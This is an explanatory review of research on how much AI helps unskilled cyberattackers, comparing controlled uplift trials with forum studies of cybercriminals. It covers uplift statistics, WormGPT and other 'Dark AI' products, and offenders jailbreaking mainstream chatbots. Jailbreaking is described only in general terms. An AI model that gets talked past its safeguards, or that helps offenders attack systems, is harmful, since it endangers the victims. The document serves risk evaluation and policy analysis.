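# How much does AI help unskilled cyberattackers? Controlled trials compared with evidence from criminal communities

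## What uplift means and how it is studied

One question in research on AI and cybercrime is whether AI lets people with little technical skill carry out computer attacks they otherwise couldn't. Researchers call the difference AI makes to such a person *uplift*, and they study it in two ways. Some run controlled trials, giving AI to one group of volunteers but not to another and comparing how far each group gets with practice attacks. Others collect field evidence about real offenders from forum posts, accounts that AI companies have banned, leaked chats, investigated attacks and court cases.

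The answers do not obviously fit together. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied cybercrime forums up to July 2026, and their main recommendation to industry, policymakers and law enforcement was "don't panic". At RAND, an American research organisation, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available AI agent on hacking exercises and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

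Both findings can be right, because Hughes and colleagues observed what offenders talk about, while Sperisen and colleagues observed what the software can do when somebody directs it at a task. A good deal has to happen before those capabilities show up in what offenders discuss, and it may take time. The message to industry in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's 2026 press release about the forum study, was "don't panic yet".

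### Two ways to put a number on uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than the same person, or a similar one, does with everything except the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the comparison should remove only the AI. People without AI still have search engines, documentation and ordinary software, and a study that takes those away will make the AI look more helpful than it is.

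The plainest measure subtracts one success rate from the other. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare a study that counts correct answers with one that counts tasks finished per hour.

The two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite order. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a hard attack from 1% to 3%, and the share who complete an easy one from 40% to 60%. Subtraction gives the easy attack the larger uplift (20 percentage points, against 2 for the hard one), while division gives the hard attack the larger uplift (a factor of 3, against 1.5 for the easy one). Out of 1,000 people who try each attack, AI adds 20 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easy one, so the hard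 attack is the bigger worry only if each success does more than ten times the damage, which neither measure accounts for.

Division also fails when nobody succeeds without AI, because the ratio is then infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that AI has enabled people to do something they could not do at all without it. In a small study, though, it can happen by chance. If none of the 50 people in a group without AI succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the size of the group), and the real ratio might be quite modest. Either form of uplift is therefore hard to interpret without both success rates and the number of people in each group.

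Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers have used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute has reserved it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user involved. The term also implies that AI helps the user. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find that AI does not improve people's performance. A trial can report zero or negative uplift.

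### What a controlled trial compares

In a controlled trial, researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with AI or to join a control group without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI probably differ in skill or motivation from people who don't, and simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences up with the effect of the tool. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which the UK institute commissioned from RAND. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants, who were in different skill tiers, access to leading AI models of 2025 and set everyone the same hacking challenges.

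Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition, in which the AI works alone. Without it, a trial can't show whether a successful participant used the AI well or passed on what it would have produced anyway. If the AI does as well alone as it does with a novice, the novice's skill no longer matters, which is a more alarming finding than ordinary uplift. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), has all three conditions. Its 40 participants formed pairs matched mainly on experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same agent and model then attacked the same targets unaided, under the same testing budget.

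Researchers disagree about how much certainty to demand of such trials. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which means that a study of a useless tool would wrongly report an effect about once in 200 tries. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05, or once in 20, and focus on the risk of missing a real effect. They argue that in safety work, overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have enough participants to detect an uplift of worrying size at least 95% of the time. They also reject treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". A trial that is too small will often find nothing significant even when the AI helps a good deal, so a claim of safety needs a separate test showing that any effect lies within limits set beforehand.

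Even a large, careful trial tests only particular people, tasks and tools. External validity is the extent to which its result holds for others. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests that, to make a sound claim, researchers should state the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison group and the period of study, and should acknowledge that anything wider needs more evidence. The period matters more for AI than for most things that trials test. Paskov and colleagues warn that models can change during a study, and a finding about the chatbots of 2025 may apply poorly to the agents of 2026.

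### Unskilled attackers and the services they can buy

"Script kiddie", or "skid", is an old hacker insult for someone who attacks computers with programs that other people wrote and that the attacker barely understands. Skids were a nuisance, and sometimes dangerous, long before AI, but they were limited by the programs they could find. According to Sperisen and colleagues, until recently skids could not exploit even a known weakness unless a more skilled programmer had prepared the code.

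Researchers usually call unskilled people "novices", but each study defines the term differently. A novice in one trial may have no technical background, while a novice in another might be a computing student who has never carried out an attack. Risk analysts tend to grade attackers by the operations they can carry out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that runs from OC1, for amateur attempts, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities.

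Unskilled offenders can pay others to do parts of the work. Hughes and colleagues describe how this trade developed. Buyers of early criminal software struggled to set it up, so a side business developed in helping them. Selling the tool and the labour together as a service eventually became more profitable, and customers stopped buying the software at all. Cybercrime-as-a-service now covers most stages of a crime. Some groups break into systems and sell the access, others rent out botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and low-paid workers with almost no technical skill run some of the routine operations.

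Because of this market, a trial's control group may not represent real offenders who work without AI. Volunteers in the control group have a search engine and some manuals, while offenders may have access to ready-made attacks and a seller who answers questions. AI could therefore improve volunteers' results a lot but add very little to what offenders can already buy.

### Chatbots, agents and the attack chain

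A chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers. Someone who asks it for a program has to copy the code, run it, notice that it has failed, and come back with the error message. An agent does these things itself. Hughes and colleagues describe a coding agent as a model trained to issue commands such as "read this file" or "write that one", combined with software that carries out the commands and returns the results to the model. The software repeats this in a loop, so the agent can try something, see what happened and try again. This is a large change for novices because they are bad at running code and making sense of errors.

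The looping matters because an attack usually takes several steps. An attack chain is the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal, such as stolen data or a ransom payment. Some steps hold attackers up far more than others, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Murray and colleagues divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a common catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and estimate the chance of success at each step.

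AI can help greatly with one step of an attack and still leave nearly every novice stuck at another. If an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the novice completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. AI that raises the chance at one step to 90% brings the total to less than 6%, while AI that raises all five to 80% brings it to about 33%. Results from a study that scores single steps can therefore look far more worrying than results from one that scores completed attacks.

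Most studies of ability use capture-the-flag challenges. These are practice tasks in which researchers hide a token, the "flag", inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and finding it proves success. The format is safe and easy to score, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that the target usually doesn't react, whereas a company under attack may have staff who notice the intruder and respond.

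AI companies try to stop criminals from getting this kind of help. Their safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. Users try to get round the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. A trial that leaves the safeguards in place measures the product as a criminal would encounter it, while a trial with few refusals comes closer to measuring the underlying model. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, participants ran into refusals from commercial models. *Beyond Automation* paired its agent with a model that seldom interrupts authorised testing on safety grounds. The two trials would therefore differ in this way even if they had the same participants and tasks.

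### From what a model can do to what victims lose

Harm from a capable model arrives by way of several steps, and AI may change some of them while leaving others alone. The model has an ability. A user gets some uplift from it. Some share of offenders adopt it for a given criminal task. They make a number of attempts, a fraction of those succeed, and each success does a certain amount of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the later steps into a formula, which for a single type of attack reads:

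Harm due to AI = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here N is the number of attacks, P the probability that an attack succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", more attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims "target uplift".

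When few offenders use an AI tool, it can have little effect on the overall success rate even if it helps its users a lot. In the earlier example of the hard attack, AI raised the success rate from 1% to 3%. If one offender in twenty uses the tool, and everyone attacks as often as before, the success rate across all offenders rises from 1% to only 1.1%. Researchers running a trial would find that AI tripled the success rate, while those observing all offenders would correctly find almost no change. The overall effect would be different if the tool drew in thousands of people who would never have tried before, or if defenders used AI to push success rates back down.

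No single kind of study covers the whole path.

| Step | The question it raises | Where researchers can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What can the model do? | Benchmarks and tests of agents working alone |
| Uplift to a user | How much more does a person achieve with it? | Controlled trials |
| Adoption | What share of offenders use it for a given task? | Forum posts, leaked chats, banned accounts |
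| Attempts | How many attacks do they launch? | Banned accounts, investigated attacks |
| Successes | How many attacks reach their goal? | Investigated attacks, court cases |
| Damage | What do victims lose? | Investigated attacks, court cases, records of losses |

Trials and field evidence have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Everyone in a trial attempts the attack because a researcher asked them to, so a trial cannot show whether AI leads anyone to take up crime. Field evidence concerns people who do commit crimes, but it has no control group, so it cannot show whether an offender who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. It also covers only activity that comes to light. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts, and acknowledge that posts on open forums don't show what happens in invitation-only groups or private conversations. Researchers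 can try to get round these gaps through triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods whose errors have different causes.

The answers matter to AI companies because their own safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the frameworks require stronger protection. Murray and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as "if-then": if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, then the developer puts specified protections in place.

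Researchers currently read the evidence in three ways. Hughes and colleagues conclude from the forums that little has changed for unskilled criminals. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues is the main support for the view that AI helps some people more than others, and helps more with some parts of an attack than with others. Sperisen and colleagues hold that agents have overtaken the chatbots in that trial and have put attacks within novices' reach.

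## The view that little has changed for unskilled criminals

Hughes and colleagues regard laboratory studies as a poor guide to crime. Skilled researchers with good equipment can get an AI model to do many alarming things, but offenders ignore many attacks that work in a laboratory. For example, criminals hardly ever use Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory. A new method has to fit into an offender's business and pay better than the old one, so Hughes and colleagues looked for methods that offenders had actually adopted.

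The researchers studied the "cybercrime underground", the small operators and hobbyists who meet on forums, and excluded organised crime groups and governments. This scope suits a question about unskilled people because many of them go to forums for tools, advice and company.

### How the researchers searched the forums

The CrimeBB archive covers more than 15 years of forum posts and chat messages. The researchers searched it for the names of AI products and for general terms such as "LLM", "prompt" and "model". When a post matched, they kept the entire thread, because a reply often makes little sense without the question above it. The search returned 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, leaving 97,895.

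Words like "model" have many other uses, so a good number of those threads probably had little to do with AI. The researchers chose about 3,200 to read by hand, using three methods:

- They took 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates.
- They took another 300 from across the topics that a computer program had found by grouping similar threads.
- They had an AI model, gpt-oss-20b, look for threads about "vibe coding", which means telling an AI in ordinary language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code it writes. This supplied the remaining 2,603.

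Two researchers analysed the selection, and one of them went on to read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The AI model was bad at finer distinctions, such as whether somebody had used AI to get past an obstacle, and the researchers discarded those labels. About eight in ten of the threads it picked were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the random ones. On their own, they would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. This skew is helpful for a question about novices, because roughly four-fifths of the threads in the selection came from a search aimed at AI coding. Stories of beginners succeeding with it therefore had a good chance of being included, unless the model missed them.

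The first version of the study, from March 2026, ended there. A revision in August added data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads for this extension and reported on them separately because they see January 2026 as a turning point. Around then, software companies began using new Claude models for coding on a large scale. The study's evidence about agents is therefore much thinner than its evidence about chatbots.

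### WormGPT and other "Dark AI"

Within months of ChatGPT's release, sellers on cybercrime forums were advertising their own AI products, which Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI". WormGPT became one of the best known. The sellers usually described the products as chatbots with the safeguards removed, and often claimed to have retrained them on hacking material. If they had worked as advertised, they would have been close to ideal for novices, who could have asked for tools or lessons at any hour without being refused.

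Many forum members wanted these products. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of crime, and posted excited accounts of a chatbot that was willing to discuss illegal things (mostly in very general terms). But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used the products successfully, either to learn or to build something that worked. Users reported that the products couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert guidance. One much-publicised product soon left the market, and in 2024 people who said they were its developers complained about the press coverage. They wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results from a free model.

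Talk of Dark AI has declined since early 2024. Forum members now mostly try to jailbreak mainstream chatbots instead, with mixed and usually short-lived success.

Academic research on criminal AI services goes back to 2023, when Zilong Lin and colleagues collected data on 212 of them. The services ran on only eight underlying systems, according to the summary by Hughes and colleagues. Lin's team had the services write malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, then tested the emails and websites on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers got basic attack code from the services, but the experiment didn't show what a beginner could have done with it. Models, tools and safeguards have also changed a great deal since 2023.

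A more recent study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), covers January to July 2025. The researchers used a search tool from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. It returned 12,707 threads, and after reviewing a summary of each, they kept 163 from 21 forums. In 50 of those threads people discussed 27 criminal AI products, but only six products came up more than twice. WormGPT had 13 mentions, FraudGPT 9 and DarkGPT 8, while ChatGPT had 32 in the threads about legal tools. Some criminal products disappeared after a few months because nobody was buying. Many were mainstream models resold through a chat interface with a jailbreak, according to *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a Help Net Security news report on the study.

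Dupont and colleagues included some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, whereas Hughes and colleagues observed forums that anyone can join. Experienced offenders were sceptical of the criminal products in both studies, but Dupont and colleagues saw more signs of experts at work. They rated about 32% of the conversations as showing a high level of technical knowledge and 40% a low one, and they found programmers offering to host models for customers or to build systems that telephone victims. They describe an emerging market with products of variable and untested quality. Their judgement is less dismissive than that of Hughes and colleagues, although several of those offering to build systems claimed professional experience and so were hardly novices.

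Dark AI products attracted a lot of attention despite having few satisfied users. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is because playing with Dark AI and talking about it is a way to take part in hacker culture, much as beginners have long installed Kali Linux, an operating system full of security tools, without doing much with it. The researchers are also sceptical about AI as a private hacking tutor, because newcomers value the friendships and sense of identity that come with learning to hack as much as the knowledge, and few go to a forum to talk to a chatbot.

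### Who got help with coding

Forum members did find mainstream chatbots useful for programming, but mostly for ordinary programming. One had spent an hour trying scripts to sort email when ChatGPT supplied one that worked the first time. Most success stories were like this and came from people's day jobs and hobby projects. The chatbot replaced things programmers already did, such as searching for an error message or copying a few lines from a help site.

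The benefit went largely to people who could already code. Many users argued that you have to know what to ask for and be able to tell which part of the answer is broken. Experienced members often mocked the AI-made criminal tools that others posted. After one user explained how to disguise malware using DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

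Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, meaningfully improve malicious code or make remote-control malware harder to detect. They found no serious malware for sale that contained AI, and no community trading advice on how to get a model to write malware. They also looked for a trade in AI agents that do the routine work of a criminal business, such as setting up servers or managing botnets, and found none up to the end of 2025.

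Low-skilled offenders already had access to ready-made scripts, which they could buy from the developer or get free once the scripts had become less effective. This is a large part of the case that little has changed, since AI makes a difference only if it improves on these scripts.

All of this evidence depends on what people choose to say about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that those who do best with AI may keep quiet about it. They still think real gains would have been more visible, because a reliable method would have brought status and customers to its inventor.

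### Where AI caught on

AI uptake was clearest among people who earn a little from each of a very large number of pages, posts or messages. These schemes depended on automation long before ChatGPT. In search-engine spam, for instance, offenders fill websites with text, push the sites up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. From 2024 many complained that their income was falling. They blamed the AI summaries that Google now puts above its results, and the growing number of people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. They responded by using AI to produce even more pages.

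Other members generated e-books, ran social media bots, or made logos and marketing text for cryptocurrency scams. Some planted material on sites that the major chatbots draw on, such as Reddit, to try to get the chatbots to recommend their brands. The profits were often small, in some cases a few hundred dollars a week. The schemes also took a surprising amount of work, as people edited the text to make it sound human and introduced their bots gradually so that the platforms wouldn't ban them.

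Romance fraudsters used AI to keep up conversations with more victims at once and to make pictures and voices. In early 2025 one described answering messages in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a false face. But forum members thought AI had also made potential victims more suspicious, and that some now got their romance from chatbots directly. A few fraudsters went back to holding conversations themselves, with fewer people and at a higher price. Forum discussion of fake voices and video used against companies was mostly about news reports, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups are responsible for those attacks.

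A more disturbing example is the sale of fake nude images of real women, which one advertiser offered in 2023 for a dollar each. Buyers needed no skill. The researchers consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than any help AI has given to traditional cybercrime.

The view that little has changed applies mainly to breaking into computers. AI clearly raised the output of some spammers and fraudsters, many of whom had limited technical ability.

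The amount of discussion about AI tools is a poor measure of how useful criminals find them. Threads about automated article-writing peaked early and then became steadily rarer, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success, since people had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask. Threads about Dark AI also became rarer, but the researchers interpret that decline as a sign of disappointment. The two trends looked alike, so the researchers had to read the posts to tell them apart.

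The other large forum study of 2026 counted mentions of AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine communities on Dread, a large discussion forum on the dark web, for 32 AI-related expressions. Of about 373,000 posts and comments made between February 2018 and January 2026, only 1,102 (0.30%) contained any of them. The rate rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the mentions were in the hacking community, where about one post or comment in a hundred referred to AI. The community devoted to banks had three mentions in eight years, and the one for money laundering had five.

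Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that offenders have "rapidly but unevenly absorbed" AI and that it "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge. "Saturates" is too strong for a share of one item in a hundred, which fits better with the view that AI had been a minor subject of conversation. The results differ in one respect from those of Hughes and colleagues, who saw the most uptake in money-making schemes, while the fraudsters on Dread hardly mentioned AI. This may be because the Dread communities deal in stolen cards, forged documents and bank fraud, and have little to do with spam or romance scams.

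### What changed in 2026

From January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did. They used it overwhelmingly for the general programming that an illegal business needs, and much less for tasks specific to cybercrime. Members began to advertise their AI skills and to hire people who had them. They discussed agents mainly for dull administrative jobs and for running bots.

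Hughes and colleagues report many complaints from beginners who couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools, and growing frustration with AI-written programs that had become hard to maintain. Scammers sold fake access to Claude. A typical thread in these months began with someone announcing a finished AI-assisted project and moved on to complaints that it made no money. Freelance programming work was becoming scarce, prices were falling, and some fraudsters were taking low-paid manual jobs to get by. AI help with coding gives little advantage when everyone has it, and the researchers describe it as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush".

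Those unprofitable projects could still show uplift in the sense that trials measure, if their creators used AI to build working programs they couldn't have built before. Hughes and colleagues mainly ask whether AI has changed the criminal economy, and the answer could be no even while many beginners are becoming somewhat more capable.

The researchers changed some of their wording after seeing the new data. The version that Hughes and colleagues presented for the peer-reviewed Workshop on the Economics of Information Security has the March abstract, which describes AI as a replacement for pasting code, checking errors and consulting cheatsheets, without giving an end date. The August revision limits this description to the period up to the end of 2025. They had written earlier that AI coding "may well" become standard practice among cybercriminals, and in the revision they report seeing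 this happen. They also stopped calling the productivity gains "small-scale". They kept their advice not to panic and extended their main negative finding to the middle of 2026.

### The two futures in the title

Hughes and colleagues compare their observations with two imaginary futures, one with a lot of disruption and one with little. They call the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the *Ghost in the Shell* anime series, in which waves of crime seem to come from nowhere in a heavily networked society. In this future, one person can buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does most of what a chain of cybercrime services does today. People would still have some work to do, because the tools would be unreliable and both the police and rival gangs would interfere. But crime would be organised quite differently, and the gangs would soon compete for the same hijacked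 computers and customers.

In the milder future, which they call "vibercrime", offenders adopt AI piecemeal and the business of crime changes little. Skilled programmers become modestly more productive. Unskilled people can get started more easily, and they put large numbers of fragile programs on the market that they don't understand. A criminal business may also need fewer staff.

Even the milder future therefore includes some uplift for novices, so the researchers made quite a strong claim in the March abstract when they wrote that worrying about the "vibercriminal" might already overstate what had happened. They concede a little more in the discussion, where they find elements of both futures in a very mundane form. Coding assistants are spreading, as they would under vibercrime, and the spammers who run large fleets of bots and websites against platforms' automated defences faintly resemble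 the Stand-Alone Complex.

### Why the researchers expect slow adoption

Their expectations come partly from a theory of how criminal technologies spread. In 2021 Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton, Rainer Böhme and Ben Collier (also an author of the new study) argued that cybercrime is a form of entrepreneurship and described six stages that a new criminal use of technology goes through. The last column of this table compares the forum findings with those stages.

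| Stage | What it involves | What the forums showed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the new activity possible | Cheap chatbots from late 2022, then coding agents |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need certain skills or resources | Users had to know enough to find and fix the AI's mistakes |
| Pathways to scale | Entrepreneurs look for ways to grow beyond experiments | Mass-produced web pages, e-books and bot accounts |
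| Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Editing, supervision and trouble finding paying customers |
| Defenders | Growth depends on defenders being absent or ineffective | AI companies' safeguards and platforms' detection of bots |
| Saturation | Competition sets a limit | Falling advertising income and warier victims |

A technology can stall at any of these stages, and most experiments fail before they grow. Controlled trials mainly concern the second stage. Even if AI removed the skill barrier entirely, an offender would still have to find customers, get past defenders and compete with other offenders doing the same.

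It is also hard to innovate in the criminal economy. Hughes and colleagues point out that small criminal businesses have no research budgets or investors, and that useful information spreads poorly among people who can't trust each other. New kinds of attack nearly always come from universities, security companies and government agencies. The underground is good at adapting mature technology that others have developed. AI models would follow this pattern, since almost nobody on the forums could build an advanced one.

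According to the researchers, programming is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, where success depends more on administration, customer service, moving money and keeping servers running. If they are right, a lack of programming skill wasn't holding many criminal businesses back, so a tool that makes programming easy would help few of them. AI that handled administration might help criminals more, and the researchers expect offenders to borrow such tools from legitimate companies.

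Legitimate companies have had trouble with AI too. The researchers cite evidence that start-ups often face high costs in adapting it to their needs. They also cite a study from early 2025 in which experienced software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so that result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. But a criminal would still have to go through the same trial and error with fewer resources, and often when an old script that worked was already available.

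Hacker culture also slows the adoption of AI. Hackers have traditionally admired technical mastery, and some forum members dismiss AI coding as lazy or worry that it is eroding their skills. Others say that using AI well is a skill, which would let them adopt it without losing status. Members were still arguing about this in the threads the researchers read.

### What they claim and what they leave open

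Hughes and colleagues are confident that up to mid-2026 there was no empirical evidence of major structural disruption to the "hacking" side of cybercrime. They accept that some offenders may have found AI useful for technical work, and that a major innovation could still come. They also think the real innovation may be happening elsewhere, such as among AI enthusiasts who have never been part of the hacking scene. If closed groups had found something important, the researchers would expect related tools and guides to be traded on open forums eventually.

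The University of Edinburgh said of cybercriminals, in its statement on the March findings, that AI was "not delivering them real benefits in their own work". That goes further than the August revision, which describes them as routinely using AI to write code.

The forecast of slow change also depends on what legitimate companies do. Hughes and colleagues suggest that they found few new criminal markets because most companies had not yet managed to automate work fully with agents, and they think criminal markets will probably follow if companies succeed. They report that industry took up the new coding models on a large scale only around January 2026, and their data end in July. If criminals copy mature technology after a delay, six months of little change is roughly what one would expect at first, whether or not a large change is coming.

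Unskilled attackers could pose a new danger even if the "don't panic" message is right. According to the University of Edinburgh statement, the immediate threat comes from companies and members of the public who install poorly secured AI systems, which expose them to attacks that take little effort or skill. Novices could then do more damage without using AI themselves, because their targets would be weaker. A trial that gives everyone the same targets would miss this effect, and so would a search of the forums for offenders who use AI.

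## The view that AI helps, but unevenly: results of controlled trials

Controlled trials have a comparison group, which the forum studies lack. Most have found that AI helps, but how much varies greatly with the person, the task and the tool.

RAND's trial of 157 people found little statistically significant uplift, while a study of 40 people found that AI more than doubled the average score. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies recruited very different people, used different kinds of AI and measured success in different ways.

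### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three complete attack chains, each with a series of questions. The AI group used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, not as agents. The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

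On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence that novices gain more as "limited".

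### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

Whether an 18-point difference is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of people in each group.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose 33 novices work with AI and 10 of them succeed, while 33 others work without it and 4 succeed. The success rates are 30% and 12%, which is a gap of 18 points. The usual approximate formula for the 95% interval around such a gap is:

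(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. The formula gives 18 percentage points plus or minus 19, so the interval runs from roughly −1 to 37.

The interval shows which true uplifts are reasonably compatible with the data. It includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant. But 18 points is in the middle of the interval, so the data fit a true uplift of 36 points about as well as they fit no uplift. It would therefore be a serious mistake to report that AI made no difference in this trial.

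If the groups were twice as large and the success rates stayed the same, 20 of 66 would succeed against 8 of 66. The gap would still be 18 percentage points, but the interval would shrink to about 5 to 32, and the result would become significant. The larger groups would make the estimate more precise without the AI being any more helpful.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If AI raised novices' success rate from 12% to 30%, a trial with 33 people in each group would get a significant result less than half the time. Reaching the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for would take about 130 novices in each group, or 260 altogether. RAND's entire trial had 157 participants, only some of them novices.

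The result for the easiest chain is therefore inconclusive, and an 18-point uplift would matter if it were real. The harder chains are more informative, even though the differences there weren't significant either, because nearly everyone who had AI failed them. If 2 of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true success rate for people like them would be unlikely to exceed 9%, so the uplift would be unlikely to exceed 9 points, however the control group did. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025, with their safeguards in place, did not enable most participants to complete the harder attacks in a day's work.

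The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker than the evidence that novices gained at all, because it depends on comparing two uncertain estimates, a gain of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If each had a margin of error of 19 points, as in the example, the margin for the 13-point difference between them would be about 27 points. Aguirre and colleagues say the pattern may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, in which AI helps the weakest performers most, but their data are also consistent with equal gains.

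### The trouble with timing only those who finish

Another problem with the figures of 2.2 and 1.4 is that they compare only people who completed a challenge, and AI can change who those people are. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the finishers in each group may still differ, however many participants the trial has.

AI can help every novice in a trial and still raise the average time among those who finish, because people who would otherwise have failed may finish slowly. Suppose only four of ten novices could finish a challenge without AI, in two hours each. With AI, those four would take one hour each and the other six would finish in four hours each. The average time among finishers would rise from 2 hours to 2.8 hours.

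Comparing only the people who finished can bias the estimated gain in speed in either direction. If AI's mistakes led slower people to give up, the estimate would be too high. In RAND's trial, more novices completed the easiest chain with AI than without it. The extra finishers were probably among the slower ones, so the 2.2 figure may understate the gain. A safer method would be to include everyone and compare the share of each group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

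### Help with getting started

AI helped RAND's novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost to every task in the chain. They think the early help gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both.

Help with getting started can have a large effect on how many novices complete an attack. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 novices attempt a three-step attack. In the group without AI, 40 complete the first step, compared with 80 in the group with AI. In both groups, half of those who reach each of the remaining two steps complete it. In the end, 10 novices complete the attack without AI and 20 complete it with AI, so AI doubles the number of completed attacks by helping only with the first step.

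In practice, the two kinds of uplift are hard to separate. People who pass the first step only because of AI are probably less able than those who pass it unaided. If both groups then progress at the same rate, AI may well be helping the first group with the later steps too.

The distinction matters because onboarding could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, while execution uplift mainly makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers. Both recommendations go beyond the trial's results, which measured how far volunteers got with an exercise.

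### Experienced testers with a coding agent

*Beyond Automation*, the penetration-testing study that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, had much clearer results. One member of each of the 20 matched pairs had a coding agent, and all participants worked for eight hours on a simulated company network.

None of the 40 participants was a novice, so the study measures what an agent adds to existing skill. The researchers sorted participants by experience before forming the pairs, using their CVs and records of earlier projects. Twenty-six had sustained or extensive experience of penetration testing, 12 had an established practical background, and the two in the lowest category had still worked on real projects.

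Participants started with one network address and a description of what they were allowed to attack. The target had four parts, only one reachable from outside. Participants reported the weaknesses they found, and experts scored each one from 1 point (information with no demonstrated harm) to 8 (complete control of a system).

| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
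| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with a finding on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

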